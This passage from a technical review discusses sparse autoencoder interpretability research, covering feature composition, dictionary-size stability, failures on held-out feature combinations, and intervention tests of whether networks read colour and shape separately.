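Here σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. On GPT-2 Large, the correlation between when different entries were active fell by 7.5%. A language model was also slightly better at telling real examples of an entry from altered ones, with the average score rising from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance. However, reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and only 51.6% of the matched entries scored higher. The strongest penalty made entries more correlated.

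Levinson's examples also involve a different kind of split. A single entry for "cookies" became one for baking and others for web browsers. This separated two meanings that one entry had merged, which is different from splitting "red square" to get a "red" entry that also applies to circles. Nobody seems to have tried the penalty on a grid of known combinations.

### Whether larger dictionaries find stable features

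Leask and colleagues concluded that larger dictionaries were unlikely to converge on a single correct list. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They suppose that each activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that if every set of K atoms occurs together, with enough variety in their strengths, no other dictionary can rebuild the activations with fewer active entries. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many active entries.

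Coloured shapes don't meet these conditions. Red and blue never occur in the same object, and the strengths may not vary at all. So a code using the nine colour-shape pairs can be sparser than one using the six individual values without contradicting the theorem. The condition that every set of atoms must occur resembles full support, but it concerns what a researcher needs to identify the features rather than what the network needs to form them.

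Peng and colleagues also prove that, under somewhat different conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of the most common atoms. Their example is someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk. A single word for both saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. The theory predicts that composed entries, which they call molecules, will eventually break up into atoms.

They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. They also followed a small dictionary's entry for words beginning with "a". A medium-sized dictionary replaced it with composites such as "a" plus "ab", and the largest had separate entries for "a" and "ab".

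This appears to contradict Leask and colleagues, who found more composition in larger dictionaries. The results probably differ because Leask and colleagues' dictionaries used between 35 and 44 active entries per input at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries as the largest, the general "a" entry no longer disappeared. Overly strict sparsity may therefore cause many composed entries.

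Stability is a limited test. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier result in which two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting weights, shared just 30% of their features. A stable entry also isn't necessarily an atom. If every coloured shape has the same strength of colour and shape, the nine colour-shape pairs could reappear in every dictionary large enough to hold them.

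### Failures on new combinations

A dictionary can also fail on combinations missing from its own training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this with simulated activations, where they knew the true features. They took up to 10,000 features, only a few of them active at a time, and compressed them linearly into fewer dimensions. The test was to decide whether one feature's strength exceeded 0.5 when features that never occurred together in training were combined.

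A linear probe can fail here even though the activations are perfectly additive. When there are more features than dimensions, different sets of features can produce similar activations, so there may be no single linear boundary that separates the cases in which the target feature is strong from the rest. A probe can also rely on features that usually accompany the target, much as the image recognisers probably used colour as evidence about shape.

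Non-linear methods need far fewer dimensions than linear probes to read features. For a million features with 100 active at once, the theoretical formulas, which leave out constant factors, give about 920 dimensions for non-linear methods and 20,000 for linear ones. Many transformers have a few thousand dimensions, which is between these two estimates.

Sparse autoencoders are non-linear, but they did no better than probes on the raw activations. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code separately for each input:

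½ × (squared rebuilding error) + λ × (sum of absolute strengths)

With the true dictionary, this method got about 97% of the held-out cases right at every size tested. With the autoencoder's own dictionary, it barely improved on the autoencoder. The main problem was therefore the dictionary entries, many of which pointed in the wrong directions. A better way of reading them couldn't correct that. More training data didn't fix the autoencoders either.

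Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose learning the dictionary by alternating between this search and updates to the entries. With up to 500 features, this method was 92% accurate on held-out combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of features, it was less accurate than the probe because its dictionary became inaccurate too. They regard better dictionary learning at large scale as the main unsolved problem.

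Their results on real language models are much weaker evidence. On Gemma 2 2B, the proposed method averaged 95.8% on eight text classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder and 95.6% for a probe on raw activations. These tests did not hold out any combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark does this for known concepts in ordinary text.

Given the simulation, a probe's failure on held-out cells may come from a joint representation, but heavy superposition in a factorised network can also cause it. This ambiguity matters less for a small network trained only on colour and shape than for a large language model, because the small network usually has more dimensions than features.

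### What to do with a "red square" entry

A "red square" entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary shows little more than that red squares have a recognisable direction in that layer. It doesn't establish that the network represents colour and shape jointly, even if there is no separate "red" entry. Separate colour and shape entries, such as "red" and "square", are more informative if they accurately reconstruct every combination, because the layer must then represent each combination as roughly the sum of its colour and shape. Later layers may still treat each pair as its own item.

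The tester should therefore calculate the interaction term or the additive fit from the activations themselves. If the layer is close to additive, the "red square" entry is probably a by-product of sparsity.

Only an intervention can settle the remaining question of whether the later layers read colour and shape separately. It should change the activations to those predicted for a combination that the network never saw in training, such as a blue circle. Swapping the "red square" entry for the "blue square" entry would be useless, because it should work whether or not the later layers read colour and shape separately. Swapping only the colour part also proves little if the target is a familiar combination, since in an additive layer the result is simply the activations of a real blue square.

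If several non-linear layers follow the swap and the network answers both "blue" and "circle", it can use the parts separately. If it fails to give both answers, but the same swap works for trained combinations, its later layers probably depend on familiar pairs.

For a pretrained network, whose training combinations are unknown, the tester can remove parts instead. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a framework that keeps or removes subsets of entries and measures whether their effects on the network's output add up. If the network reads shape and colour separately, removing the red part should leave the answer "square" intact, and removing the square part should leave "red" intact. If either removal disrupts both answers, the later layers are using the two properties in combination.
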